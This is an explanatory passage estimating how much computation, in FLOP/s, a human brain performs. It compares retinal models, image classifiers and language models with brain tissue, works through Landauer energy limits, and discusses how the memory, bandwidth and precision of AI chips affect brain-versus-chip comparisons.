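The two networks probably use more computation than the retina's job requires. Their designers wanted accurate predictions and had little reason to make the networks as small as possible. When Spieler and colleagues looked for a smaller network to imitate a cortical neuron, they found one with about 200 times fewer parameters. The image classifier EfficientNet-B2, running at ten pictures per second, needs only half as much computation as Maheswaranathan's retinal network, even though it takes in larger pictures, in colour. Predicting a cell's activity from moment to moment takes more frequent updates than naming pictures, which may explain part of the difference.

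A network can also predict the retina's response correctly but produce it in a different way. Virgili and Marre describe a network that correctly predicted the response to a missing flash. Researchers who studied the network suggested that the response came from several types of cell with different timing converging on one ganglion cell, but later work traced it to an inhibitory cell whose synapses weaken with use. The size of a network is therefore a poor guide to how much work the retina does, even when the network's predictions are good.

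But neither network does everything the retina does. Both used small black-and-white images and a narrow range of scenes, and neither adjusts to changing light. They also predict each cell separately, though the brain may use the way cells fire together. Baccus pointed out to Carlsmith that accuracy scores don't show how much the errors matter. A model could score well and still fail to detect a tiger in the bushes.

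### Is the rest of the brain like the retina?

Even a perfect figure for the retina might not apply to the rest of the brain. The retina changes less with experience than the cortex, and its neurons have fewer connections. Signals in the retina mostly travel in one direction, while the cortex has many loops that return signals to earlier stages. The retina also has to be thin and transparent, because light passes through its other cells to reach the receptors.

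Not all of these differences suggest that the cortex does more computation for its size than the retina. Moravec argued that vision matters so much to survival that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into ordinary brain tissue. Markus Meister, who has studied the retina for decades, told Carlsmith that it is not especially simple. It probably has around a hundred types of cell and uses almost every known neurotransmitter. Learning is probably the most worrying difference, because a program that only has to imitate a fixed retina could leave out most of the computation that learning requires.

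### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

The visual cortex resembles the rest of the brain more than the retina does, and machines do some of its work too. By 2020, programs could sort photographs into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people. Parts of these programs respond to edges, curves and colours, much as neurons in the visual cortex do. In one study, a network trained to recognise objects predicted about half of the explainable variation in the firing of neurons in V1, the first area of the cortex to process most visual signals.

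This sounds more impressive than it is, because most of the variation had nothing to do with the pictures. In only about half of the neurons did the pictures explain more than 15% of the variation, and in those neurons they explained 28% on average. If the network predicted half of that, it accounted for about

0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5 = 7%

of the activity in V1 as a whole. V1 also responds to things that an image classifier never deals with. In mice, its activity changes with the animal's own movements and with where the animal thinks it is in a maze.

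Carlsmith therefore had to guess how much of the visual cortex's capacity goes to the kind of work a classifier does, and how much more computation EfficientNet-B2 would need to recognise objects as well as a person. Classifiers of the time did much worse on photographs unlike those they were trained on, and small changes to a picture could fool them. People can also recognise far more than 1,000 things, including about 5,000 faces.

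In his middle estimate, 1% of the visual cortex's capacity goes to classifying images, and fully human performance takes 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. If the visual cortex has 1–10% of the brain's neurons, the classifier's job takes up between one ten-thousandth and one thousandth of the brain. Scaling up from the 10^10 FLOP/s that EfficientNet-B2 needs at ten pictures per second gives

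10^10 × 100 ÷ 10^−3 = 10^15 FLOP/s

at the low end and 10^16 at the high end. Other guesses gave him totals from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17, nearly the same range as he got by counting synaptic events. But he made up the inputs, as he readily admits, so the agreement means very little. Starting with a program that also finds where each object is could raise the totals further, since one of the best of these took 300 times as much computation per picture.

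Asking what share of the visual cortex a classifier replaces may not make sense. Carlsmith compares it to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces. The wheelbarrow does something useful that the legs also help to do, but we can't derive a percentage from that.

The method also works only if the brain does the chosen task efficiently. If someone takes a minute to multiply two long numbers using a tenth of their brain, and a computer can do the same multiplication with one FLOP, then the whole brain would manage 10 FLOPs per minute, or about 0.17 FLOP/s, which is absurdly low. Object recognition is a much better choice because animals have always needed it to find food and avoid predators, but there is no clear way to tell how efficiently the brain does it.

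### Sound, speech and translation

Other people have applied the method to hearing and language. In 2005 Ray Kurzweil used the work of Lloyd Watts, whose programs imitated parts of the human auditory system, to estimate that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10^11 calculations per second. He assumed that the regions that do this make up 0.1% of the brain, which gave 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

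In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, the engineer Eric Drexler compared several AI systems with the brain. Deep Speech 2, a program from the Chinese company Baidu, could transcribe English and Mandarin about as accurately as people, and needed about 10^9 FLOP/s to keep up with one speaker. If this job takes at least 0.1% of the brain's activity, the whole brain is equivalent to at most 10^12 FLOP/s. Google's translation system needed about 10^11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second. Drexler compared that with 1% of the brain, which gives 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

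After also considering vision programs, he judged that a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s would probably have at least ten times the brain's capacity. He based each task's share on how much of the brain's activity it might use, not on the size of a particular region. This makes sense for a task like translation, which draws on memory and general knowledge as well as grammar, but makes the share very hard to measure. If translating took 10% of the brain's activity instead of 1%, the estimate for the whole brain would fall to 10^12 FLOP/s. It would rise to 10^15 if translating as well as a person took 100 times as much computation as Google's system.

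All these estimates are biased low. The method works only for jobs that machines can already do, and those tend to be the jobs that need less computation. Until about 1990, Moravec and other roboticists had computers that performed about a million instructions per second, so they could hardly have built a vision program that needed a trillion, even if human vision required that many. As computers get faster, people can apply the method to harder jobs, and the estimates may rise for that reason alone.

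### Language models

Language models are now the most natural machines to use for a functional estimate, because a single model can write, translate, program and answer questions on almost any subject. A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers it learns in training, and many models use only a small share of them for any given token. The parameters used are called active, and for each token the computer performs about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter.

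A model with 49 billion active parameters therefore needs

2 × 4.9 × 10^10 ≈ 10^11 FLOPs per token.

At 100 tokens per second, this comes to 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of the range that Carlsmith got by counting synaptic events. English averages about four tokens for every three words, so at a speaking pace of 160 words per minute the model would need only about 4 × 10^11 FLOP/s. These figures exclude the computation that relates each token to earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.

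The calculation shows that 10^13 FLOP/s is enough, given the right training, for many tasks that once required a person, but not that it is enough for everything a brain does. Language models equal or beat most people at some written tasks but fail at others that people find easy, and a model that handles only text can't see, walk or catch a ball. If such a model did a tenth of the brain's work, the whole brain's work would take 10^14 FLOP/s, and if it did a hundredth, 10^15. But no part of the brain does the same set of jobs as a language model, so there is no good way to choose between these shares.

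A model also learns from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so it can sometimes reproduce an answer that a person would have to work out. Reproducing an answer may take less computation than working it out.

The speed at which a model produces tokens can be misleading too, because many models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. A fairer measure is the total computation used on a task divided by the time a person would take. Suppose a problem takes a person an hour. A model that solves it in 10,000 tokens uses 10^15 FLOPs, or about 3 × 10^11 FLOP/s over the hour. If the problem instead takes 1,000 copies of the model running in parallel, each writing 100,000 tokens, the total is 10^19 FLOPs, or about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The same model can therefore seem to need much less computation than a brain on one problem and more on another.

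Outsiders can't make this calculation for the most capable models, because the leading developers don't publish how many parameters their models have or how many they use for each token. Outsiders can make it for models whose developers release the parameters, but those models may fail at some tasks that the most capable ones can do.

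## Limits set by the brain's energy supply

The brain's energy supply limits how fast it can compute, because physics sets a minimum energy for some steps in a computation. Estimating this limit doesn't require a model of the brain's neurons or a machine that does part of their work. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025), the brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy, or roughly 20 watts. Dividing this power by the minimum energy per step gives the maximum number of these steps the brain could perform each second.

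### The least energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit of information always releases heat. The smallest possible amount, now called the Landauer limit, is

E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693.

The limit follows from the second law of thermodynamics. A memory cell that holds an unknown bit could be in either of two states, but after a computer resets it to 0, it can be in only one. Under the second law, the total number of possible arrangements of the cell and its surroundings can't fall. Since the reset halves the number of possible states of the cell, it must at least double the number of possible arrangements of the surroundings, which happens when they absorb heat.

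At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the limit is

1.38 × 10^−23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^−21 joules.

A power of 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, therefore allows at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 erasures per second.

This limit is on the high side, since perhaps 40% of the brain's energy goes to upkeep instead of signalling. Excluding the energy used for upkeep would lower the limit only to about 4 × 10^21.

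Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, started with the same 20 watts but got 1.6 × 10^22, because he took the Landauer limit at body temperature to be 1.3 × 10^−21 joules, less than half the correct value. He doesn't show his calculation, but he probably used the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm, since kT times the base-10 logarithm gives 1.29 × 10^−21 joules. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) gives the limit as 2.97 × 10^−21 joules, which agrees with the calculation above.

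### From erased bits to FLOPs

Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. A computer that adds 58 and 23 gets 81, but 81 alone doesn't reveal which two numbers it added. If each number has n bits, the computer starts with 2n bits and ends with about n, so it erases at least n bits unless it keeps one of the inputs. Real circuits also erase many bits along the way. The maximum number of operations on 20 watts therefore depends on the kind of arithmetic and the circuit:

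| Operation | Bits erased | Most operations per second on 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| Any 8-bit operation, counting only the lost input | 8 | 9 × 10^20 |
| 8-bit multiplication, efficient digital design | 512 | 10^19 |
| 8-bit multiplication, one bit for each of 3,000 transistors | 3,000 | 2 × 10^18 |
| 32-bit multiplication, one bit for each of 20,000 transistors | 20,000 | 3 × 10^17 |

These limits apply to a computer that does ordinary arithmetic with the brain's energy supply. They don't limit how many FLOPs a computer needs to match a brain, because the brain may do something else that uses less energy but takes many FLOPs to imitate. Carlsmith explains this with his bridge analogy. Suppose each brick in a bridge needs a pound of mortar, and the old bridge contains 100,000 pounds of it. If the old bridge is made of brick, 100,000 bricks are enough for a new one, but if it is made of steel,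 which may need much less mortar, we can't work out from the mortar how many bricks would do the same job.

Some calculations take many FLOPs but don't have to erase any information. David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, gave Carlsmith the example of splitting a number into two prime factors. The number and its factors determine each other, so no information has to be lost. But finding the factors of a number hundreds of digits long takes an enormous amount of arithmetic.

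Turning the energy limit into a limit on FLOP/s requires assuming that the smallest useful step in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce that step. The physicists Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel expected this to be true. Kaplan thought that computing systems rarely do much with a bit before erasing it. Riedel pointed out that someone dodging a rock has to reduce trillions of photons to a choice between left and right, discarding nearly all the information in them.

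Carlsmith found these arguments plausible but not decisive. He still thought it unlikely that matching the brain would take more FLOP/s than the limit, partly because several experts he consulted were confident that it wouldn't. He gave more weight to how much energy real neurons use than to arguments about erasing bits.

The Landauer limit can also rule out some very detailed accounts of what synapses do. Sandberg calculated that running the Hodgkin–Huxley model for each of the brain's synapses, at 1.2 million FLOP/s per synapse, would be a factor of 17 below the limit if each FLOP erased one bit. With the correct value for the limit, the factor is only 7. But 8-bit arithmetic erases at least eight bits per operation, so even a perfect conventional computer couldn't run all these models on 20 watts at body temperature.

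### Computing without erasing

A computer can avoid the Landauer limit if it never erases information. Such a computation is logically reversible, which means its outputs always determine its inputs. For example, a computer that keeps 58 along with the sum 81 can subtract to recover 23. Longer computations produce many intermediate results, which take up memory. The computer can clear them without erasing information by copying the final answer and then running the computation backwards. In theory, any computation can work this way with a manageable increase in time and memory.

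Avoiding erasure saves energy only if the hardware wastes almost none in other ways. Engineers are far from building such hardware. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, has said that such hardware would make today's best devices look as crude as stone tablets. A major difficulty is that devices tend to waste more energy when they run faster.

Most of the experts whose views Carlsmith reports doubted that the brain computes reversibly. A neuron resets its voltage after every spike, which probably erases information about the inputs that led to it. Reversible steps would also save the brain very little energy. Lennie estimates that a cortical spike uses 2.4 × 10^9 molecules of ATP. Each molecule releases about 25 kT of energy, so a spike uses about 6 × 10^10 kT, while avoiding the erasure of one bit would save 0.69 kT.

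But Christiano noted that if useful reversible mechanisms had evolved early on, brains might have relied on them from the start. Frank thought that some processes in the brain might be close to reversible and play a part in computation, although he saw no sign in biology of what engineers in his field are trying to do. The energy limit doesn't rule out such mechanisms, but neither suggestion is evidence that they exist.

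### How far neurons are from the limit

In a 1998 study, Simon Laughlin, Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck and John Anderson used measurements from cells in the blowfly's retina to estimate how much energy, in molecules of ATP, neurons use to transmit information. Sending one bit across a chemical synapse took about 10^4 molecules. Signalling with spikes or with smoothly varying voltages, as light receptors do, took 10^6 to 10^7 molecules per bit.

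At 25 kT per molecule, these figures range from about 2.5 × 10^5 to 2.5 × 10^8 kT per bit. Laughlin and his colleagues described this as 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum. The comparison isn't exact, because that minimum is for erasing a bit rather than transmitting one, but this difference seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. *Information thermodynamics* (2024) gives a similar figure for transmission, about 10^5 kT per bit, and about 5 × 10^6 kT for a synapse to acquire one bit in learning.

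If every bit sent across a human synapse took 10^5 kT, the brain could send at most 5 × 10^16 bits per second on its 20 watts, over 100,000 times fewer than the Landauer limit allows. The energy figure comes from fly cells, and the calculation counts transmitted bits rather than operations.

Laughlin and his colleagues also found a possible reason for the brain to use many slow connections instead of a few fast ones. When noise limits a signal, a weak pathway with a low information rate uses less energy per bit than a strong one. An animal can therefore save energy by spreading information over several weak pathways.

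Sandberg instead estimated the gap from how quickly a network of neurons loses information about its earlier state. In one simple model, the network loses about one bit per spike. With 10^11 neurons firing once a second, the brain would lose 10^11 bits per second, and erasing bits at that rate would take only 3 × 10^−10 watts at the Landauer limit. The brain uses nearly 10^11 times as much power. Sandberg called the result a very weak bound, and the model leaves out most of what happens inside a neuron.

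Ma and Guo reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the brain uses only 1.26 times the Landauer limit for computing and communication. They estimated that the brain performs 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s and erases 128 bits per operation, which would require at least 2.37 watts. They compared this minimum with the about 3 watts the brain uses for those tasks. The result depends almost entirely on their estimate of the brain's speed. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the same method gives a minimum of 0.0004 watts, and the brain's energy use is nearly 8,000 times the limit. Measurements of energy per bit are better evidence because they don't require an assumption about the brain's FLOP/s.

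### Computing and communicating in the cortex

Much of the brain's energy goes to sending signals. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, separated this from the energy used for computation, by which they mean the way a neuron's inputs determine when it fires. Communication covers carrying the resulting spikes along axons and releasing neurotransmitter at synapses.

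Levy and Calvert's preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, estimates that the cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. Even 0.1 watts is far above the physical minimum. They measured a neuron's efficiency as the bits of information its output carries about its inputs per joule, and found it to be about 10^8 times lower than the ideal.

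They also used this measure to predict how many synaptic transmissions it should take to make a neuron fire. Too few give the neuron little information, while each additional one uses energy. Their two predictions, 2,000 and 2,500, are close enough to give their approach some support.

The ratio of 35 depends on where the line is drawn between computation and communication. If synapses process the spikes they receive, as some neuroscientists think, part of the energy used to release neurotransmitter should count as computation. The 0.1 watts is therefore the power used for computation under one definition, and it would be a mistake to treat it as the power needed for all the computation the cortex does.

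Chips also use far more energy to move data than to do arithmetic. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 2 × 10^−14 joules, while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 × 10^−9 joules, about 64,000 times as much.

### "A million times more efficient"

People often claim that the brain is a million times more energy-efficient than a computer. To compare energy per operation, one has to divide the brain's 20 watts by its number of operations per second, which nobody has measured. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a figure Carlsmith considered probably sufficient, the brain uses

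20 ÷ 10^15 = 2 × 10^−14 joules per operation.

A scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has cited 10^18 operations per second instead. At that rate, the brain uses 2 × 10^−17 joules per operation, a thousandth as much.

Nvidia's B200, a recent chip for AI, performs up to about 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit FLOPs per second and uses up to 1,000 watts, or 4.4 × 10^−13 joules per operation. The older V100 uses 3 × 10^−12. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* gives 21 million watts and 1.685 × 10^18 FLOP/s for Frontier, a supercomputer in the United States, which comes to 1.2 × 10^−11 joules. The table shows how many times as much energy per operation each machine uses as the brain, for three assumptions about the brain's speed:

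| Machine | Brain at 10^13 FLOP/s | Brain at 10^15 FLOP/s | Brain at 10^18 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 0.2 | 22 | 22,000 |
| V100 | 1.5 | 150 | 150,000 |
| Frontier | 6 | 620 | 620,000 |

The claim that the brain is a million times as efficient as a computer is roughly right for Frontier if the brain performs 10^18 operations per second. If it performs 10^15, the brain is about 600 times as efficient as Frontier and 22 times as efficient as the B200. At 10^13, the low end of Carlsmith's range, the B200 is more efficient than the brain. Frontier's figure is also for 64-bit arithmetic, which takes more energy than the 16-bit arithmetic that the two chips use.

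In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss claimed that a computer with the abilities of a human mind would need even more power, over 10 trillion watts. He took this to be a trillion times what the brain uses and calculated that computers would need about 120 years to catch up. Sandberg calculated from the average energy that computers used per operation that Krauss's figure implied about 4 × 10^20 operations per second, more than most estimates of the brain's speed. A B200 working at full efficiency would need about 440 watts to run at 10^15 FLOP/s.

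Comparing the energy used for a whole task avoids this problem because it doesn't require counting operations. *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* compares the brain's 20 watts with the more than 1,000 megawatt-hours used to train GPT-3, a language model from 2020. A brain would take about 5,700 years to use that much energy. But this isn't a fair comparison of the energy needed to run them, because developers train a model once and can then run many copies of it, while every person has to learn separately.

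### Is the brain near its physical limits?

The physical limits also matter for judging how far computers could surpass the brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who warns that AI could kill everyone, claimed that the brain was about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. Jacob Cannell disagreed in his 2022 essay *Brain Efficiency*, arguing that the brain is probably within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size. If so, computers that match the brain's efficiency would have little room for further improvement.

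Cannell argued that no useful machine can run at the Landauer limit, because a switch that uses so little energy would be wrong half the time. He estimated that a reliable switch needs about 50 times as much. He then applied a similar minimum to each nanometre of the brain's wiring. The wiring would need about 1 watt with an average of 10 bits per second passing along it.

Cannell assumed that each synaptic event is like multiplying two numbers with 8-bit precision. A synapse does this with a current of charged particles, and random variation in their number limits the precision. He calculated that 8-bit precision takes about 100,000 particles, so all the brain's synapses together would use 0.1 to 1 watt. Adding the power for the wiring gives a total not far below the roughly 10 watts he allowed for the whole brain.

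*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, disputes each step of Cannell's argument. A reliable switch may need more energy to hold a bit, but a machine could recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. A computer could also multiply digitally, and by the reply's calculation the minimum energy for that is thousands of times below Cannell's figure for a synapse. Moving a bit doesn't have to use any energy. For example, a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using energy, and the energy used to set it moving could be recovered when it stops.

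Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which lose all the energy in each bit they erase and in each signal they send along a wire. He agreed that reversible computers could eventually do better and that he should have written "limits for conventional computation". He also thought the reply's figure for digital multiplication ignored the wiring and circuits that a real multiplier needs.

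This concession settles that the brain isn't near the limits of thermodynamics and that Cannell's essay doesn't rule out much more efficient machines. Whether the brain is near the limit for conventional machines is harder to judge. One reader offered a $250 prize for checking Cannell's technical claims because he couldn't assess them himself.

Cannell's assumption that synapses have 8 bits of precision looks doubtful. Bartol and colleagues estimated that a synapse stores only 4.7 bits, and a single spike conveys less than that. Each bit of precision removed cuts the number of particles needed by a factor of about four. A synapse with 5 bits would therefore need about 1/64 as many particles and 1/64 as much energy at minimum.

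Others in the discussion questioned whether the limit matters much for AI, because developers could build more chips even if no chip could be more efficient than the brain. Cannell replied that this takes time and money, and that makers of advanced chips can't quickly increase their output many times over.

He also used the limit to explain why the brain is so slow. If each step already uses nearly the least energy possible, a machine that takes a thousand times as many steps per second needs a thousand times the power. By his calculation, an artificial brain as efficient as a human one would use 10 watts at a thousand steps per second, 10 kilowatts at a million and 10 megawatts at a billion. If its synapses and wiring both needed only a hundredth of the energy he assumed, it could run a hundred times as fast on the same power.

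## What is lost when a brain estimate is set beside a chip

The common claim that one modern AI chip equals a human brain, because both reach about 10^15 FLOP/s, is based only on arithmetic speed. Carlsmith thought 10^15 FLOP/s was probably enough to match the brain, and Nvidia's B200 has more than twice that on paper. But Carlsmith assumed that the computer would also have enough memory and could move data quickly enough, which may not be true of a real chip.

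### How many chips a brain would fill

AMD lists its MI355X, an AI chip released in 2025, with 288 gigabytes of memory and a peak speed of about 5 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can move data between its memory and its arithmetic units, is 8 terabytes (trillion bytes) per second.

Suppose engineers want to run a network with 10^14 synapses, the low estimate for the brain, and store each weight in one byte, or 8 bits. That is a little more than the 4.7 bits Bartol and colleagues estimated for a synapse. The weights fill 100 terabytes, so storing them takes

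10^14 bytes ÷ (2.88 × 10^11 bytes per chip) ≈ 350 chips.

If each synapse receives one spike per second, the program also has to read each weight once per second. This takes

100 terabytes per second ÷ 8 terabytes per second ≈ 12.5 chips.

The arithmetic, at 10^15 operations per second, takes a fifth of one chip. With 10^15 synapses, the first two numbers are ten times as high:

| What the chips have to do | Chips for 10^14 synapses | Chips for 10^15 synapses |
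|---|---|---|
| Perform 10^15 operations per second | 1 | 1 |
| Read every weight once per second | 13 | 125 |
| Store the weights | 350 | 3,500 |

If the computer has to store a number for every synapse, the claim that one chip equals a brain is wrong by a factor of hundreds or thousands. The 350 chips needed for storage could together perform 1.75 × 10^18 operations per second, so the brain's 10^15 would use less than 0.1% of that capacity. Zanichelli and colleagues likewise found that memory and the connections between processors are the main limits on large brain simulations.

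One byte per synapse may also be too little, because the computer has to store which neurons each synapse connects. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes about 36 bits. Carlsmith cites a 2007 estimate by Fiala that allows 16 bytes per synapse, one for its state and the rest to identify the synapse and its two neurons. At that size, 10^14 synapses would fill about 5,600 chips. A program can save most of this space if the wiring follows rules, as Izhikevich's simulation did by regenerating its connections at every step. But a particular person's wiring probably can't be compressed nearly as far.

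A machine might match people's abilities without storing anything for each synapse, so the table shows what would be enough, which may be more than is needed. But anyone who counts synapses to get 10^15 FLOP/s can't ignore the memory those synapses would take up.

### Peak speed and achieved speed

A chip reaches its peak speed only if all its arithmetic units are busy on every tick of the clock. HPCwire's *ExaFLOPS; You Keep Using That Word* calls the sum of the peak speeds of a machine's parts an aggregate figure, as opposed to an achieved one, which is measured by running a program.

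TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists both peak and achieved speeds. On its 2026 list, China's LineShine achieved 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 80% of its peak, and El Capitan in the United States achieved 1.8 × 10^18, or 64%. The test used to measure these speeds solves a very large set of equations. It suits the hardware well because the machine can do a lot of arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory.

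Computers do some other kinds of work much more slowly. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2025), Japan's Fugaku achieved 442 × 10^15 FLOP/s on the same test but only 16 × 10^15, less than 4% of that speed, on a second one (the page has 16 × 10^12, apparently a misprint). The second test uses tables filled mostly with zeros, so the machine spends much of its time fetching data. A network in which each neuron connects to a tiny fraction of the others probably resembles the second test more than the first.

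AI developers measure the same gap between peak and achieved speed as model FLOP utilisation, the fraction of a chip's peak that a model uses. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* argues that counting peak FLOP/s greatly overstates how much computation AI systems get. For example, a model that uses 40% of a chip with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s gets 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. Estimates for the brain count operations that a computer would have to complete, so the fair comparison is with a chip's achieved speed.

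### Precision

A chip's peak speed also depends on how many bits each number has. The MI355X peaks at about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s with 64-bit numbers, 2.5 × 10^15 with 16-bit numbers and 10^16 with 4-bit numbers. A brain estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s therefore equals about 13 of these chips at 64 bits, or a tenth of one at 4 bits.

Comparisons between machines often go wrong too, by treating different measures of speed as equivalent. Google advertised 42.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s for a cluster of its Ironwood chips, 25 times the measured speed of the El Capitan supercomputer at the time. As R&D World pointed out, Google's figure was a peak for 8-bit numbers, while El Capitan's was an achieved speed for 64-bit numbers, which simulations in physics and climate science need. Lower precision also explains some of the apparent progress in AI chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) reports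 that switching from 32-bit arithmetic to specialised 16-bit units made chips about ten times as fast.

Low precision seems fair for the brain, since Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be enough for synapses, but it might not be enough for every part of a model. For example, a simulation that adds thousands of tiny changes to a neuron's voltage could lose them all to rounding if it stored the voltage in 8 bits.

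### Rare spikes and dense arithmetic

AI chips are fastest at dense arithmetic, in which they multiply large blocks of numbers without checking whether any of them are zero. The brain's activity is sparse, so a dense program that updates every synapse each millisecond does nearly all its work on synapses that have received no spike. With one multiplication and one addition per update, 10^14 synapses take

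10^14 × 1,000 × 2 = 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

That is 2,000 times as much computation as one addition per synaptic event at 1 Hz, and it would need 40 MI355X chips running at peak speed. Reading every weight 1,000 times per second would take the memory bandwidth of 12,500 chips.

Carlsmith regards this as an engineering problem, not a reason to raise his estimates. He cites the chipmaker Cerebras, which claims ordinary hardware wastes 50 to 98% of the multiplications in AI programs on zeros. Cerebras sells chips meant to avoid this waste, so it has an interest in a high figure.

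A program that skips the zeros has to jump around in memory, which is also slow because memory delivers data in blocks. If a block holds 64 bytes and the program needs only one, reading the weights for 10^14 synaptic events per second would take the bandwidth of 800 chips instead of 12.5. Programmers can avoid most of this waste by storing all of a neuron's outgoing weights side by side, so that the program reads thousands of them in a row for each spike. But the program then has to deliver the results to thousands of neurons, whose voltages may be scattered across hundreds of chips.

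Even with perfectly arranged data, one operation per weight is a poor match for these chips. The MI355X can perform

(5 × 10^15 operations per second) ÷ (8 × 10^12 bytes per second) ≈ 600

operations in the time it takes to read one byte. If a program reads a one-byte weight, adds it to a voltage and moves on, the arithmetic units sit idle more than 99.8% of the time. A synapse avoids this problem because it both stores the weight and applies it.

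Comparing a brain estimate with a chip's FLOP/s becomes more misleading with each generation of chips, because arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory. Epoch AI found that chips' FLOP/s doubled every 2.3 years, while their memory capacity and bandwidth doubled every 4 years. At those rates, FLOP/s increases about 20-fold in a decade, while memory capacity and bandwidth each increase less than 6-fold.

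### Sharing weights among many users

Companies that run language models get around slow memory by serving many users at once. An MI355X can read a model's 100 billion one-byte parameters 80 times per second. If the model uses all of them for every token, a single user gets 80 tokens per second, and the chip runs at about 0.3% of its peak speed. If 100 people use the model together, the chip can apply each parameter to all their requests before reading the next one, producing 8,000 tokens per second at about 32% of its peak speed without reading any more parameters.

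Each brain serves one person, and no two people have the same synapses, but a company could run many identical copies of an artificial brain. The 350 chips that store 100 terabytes of weights have a total bandwidth of 2,800 terabytes per second. At one spike per synapse per second, they could run 28 copies from those weights, so each copy would need 12.5 chips instead of 350.

It would be hard to do much better with spikes, because different neurons fire in different copies. Suppose 100 copies run independently and a neuron fires in one of them. The chance that the same neuron fires in at least one of the other 99 during the same millisecond is less than 10%, so sharing the reads would save only about 5% of them. Copies that kept learning from separate experiences would end up with different weights, and each might eventually need its own 350 chips. This doesn't happen with language models,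 because developers usually keep a model's parameters fixed while people use it.

### What neuromorphic chips change

Neuromorphic chips imitate some features of the brain's design. They usually keep small amounts of memory next to each processing unit, and the units do most of their work only when a spike arrives. Some also use analog circuits, which represent numbers as currents or voltages. Carlsmith cites Sarpeshkar's estimate that multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 4 to 8 transistors in an analog circuit and about 3,000 in a digital one. Analog circuits are noisier, but the brain seems to work despite having noisy synapses.

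Intel's Hala Point, one of the largest neuromorphic machines, shows how this changes the comparison. Announced in 2024, it has 1,152 digital Loihi 2 chips and supports up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. Its total memory bandwidth is 16,000 terabytes per second, and it draws at most 2,600 watts. At one byte per synapse, it could read all its weights more than 100,000 times per second, so bandwidth is hardly a problem.

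Storage is a much bigger problem. Holding 10^14 synapses would take about 780 machines like Hala Point, which together could use up to 2 million watts. The 350 MI355X chips that could store the same weights would use about 500,000 watts at AMD's limit of 1,400 watts each. Memory next to the processing units is fast, but it takes up far more space per byte than the stacked memory in AI chips. Moving memory closer to the processors therefore doesn't by itself make a machine with as many synapses as a brain practical. These figures don't show that neuromorphic machines are less efficient, because they might use much less than their maximum power when spikes are rare.

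### Communication as a yardstick

Since moving data is often the bottleneck, one could compare brains and computers by how much they communicate. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* does this with traversed edges per second, or TEPS. The measure comes from the Graph 500 supercomputer test. The computer builds a large random network of points joined by links, called edges. Starting at one point, it finds all the points linked to it, then all those linked to them, and so on. Its score is the number of edges it follows per second.

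AI Impacts treats neurons as the points and synapses as the edges, and counts an edge as traversed whenever a spike arrives. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and average firing rates of 0.1 to 2 Hz, the brain's score is

(1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14) × (0.1 to 2) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

The best computer in November 2014, Sequoia in California, scored 2.3 × 10^13, just above the bottom of this range. By this measure, its communication speed was somewhere between a thirtieth of the brain's and slightly above it.

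The Graph 500 test differs from the brain's task in several ways. Its networks have about 32 links per point, while AI Impacts gives neurons 3,600 to 6,400. The largest network had 2 × 10^12 points, about 20 times the number of neurons, but only about a fifth as many links as the low estimate for the brain's synapses. AI Impacts expects these differences to matter little, and the brain's many short connections could even make its network easier to handle than a random one. A spike's timing may carry information that following a link doesn't, though one of the page's authors guessed that this would change the result by less than a factor of two. The test also scores total speed, while a real-time simulation has to deliver each spike to its target within milliseconds.

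AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* goes further and converts the score into FLOP/s. Among eight supercomputers, it found an average of 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s. If brains have the same ratio, the brain's equivalent is

(0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14) ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) × 10^12 ≈ 10^16 to 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

AI Impacts gives 0.9 to 33.7 × 10^16, because it quotes the mean ratio of 1.7 but divides by the median of 1.9. This makes little difference. The assumption that brains have the same ratio as computers matters far more, and AI Impacts acknowledges that it hasn't investigated this assumption.

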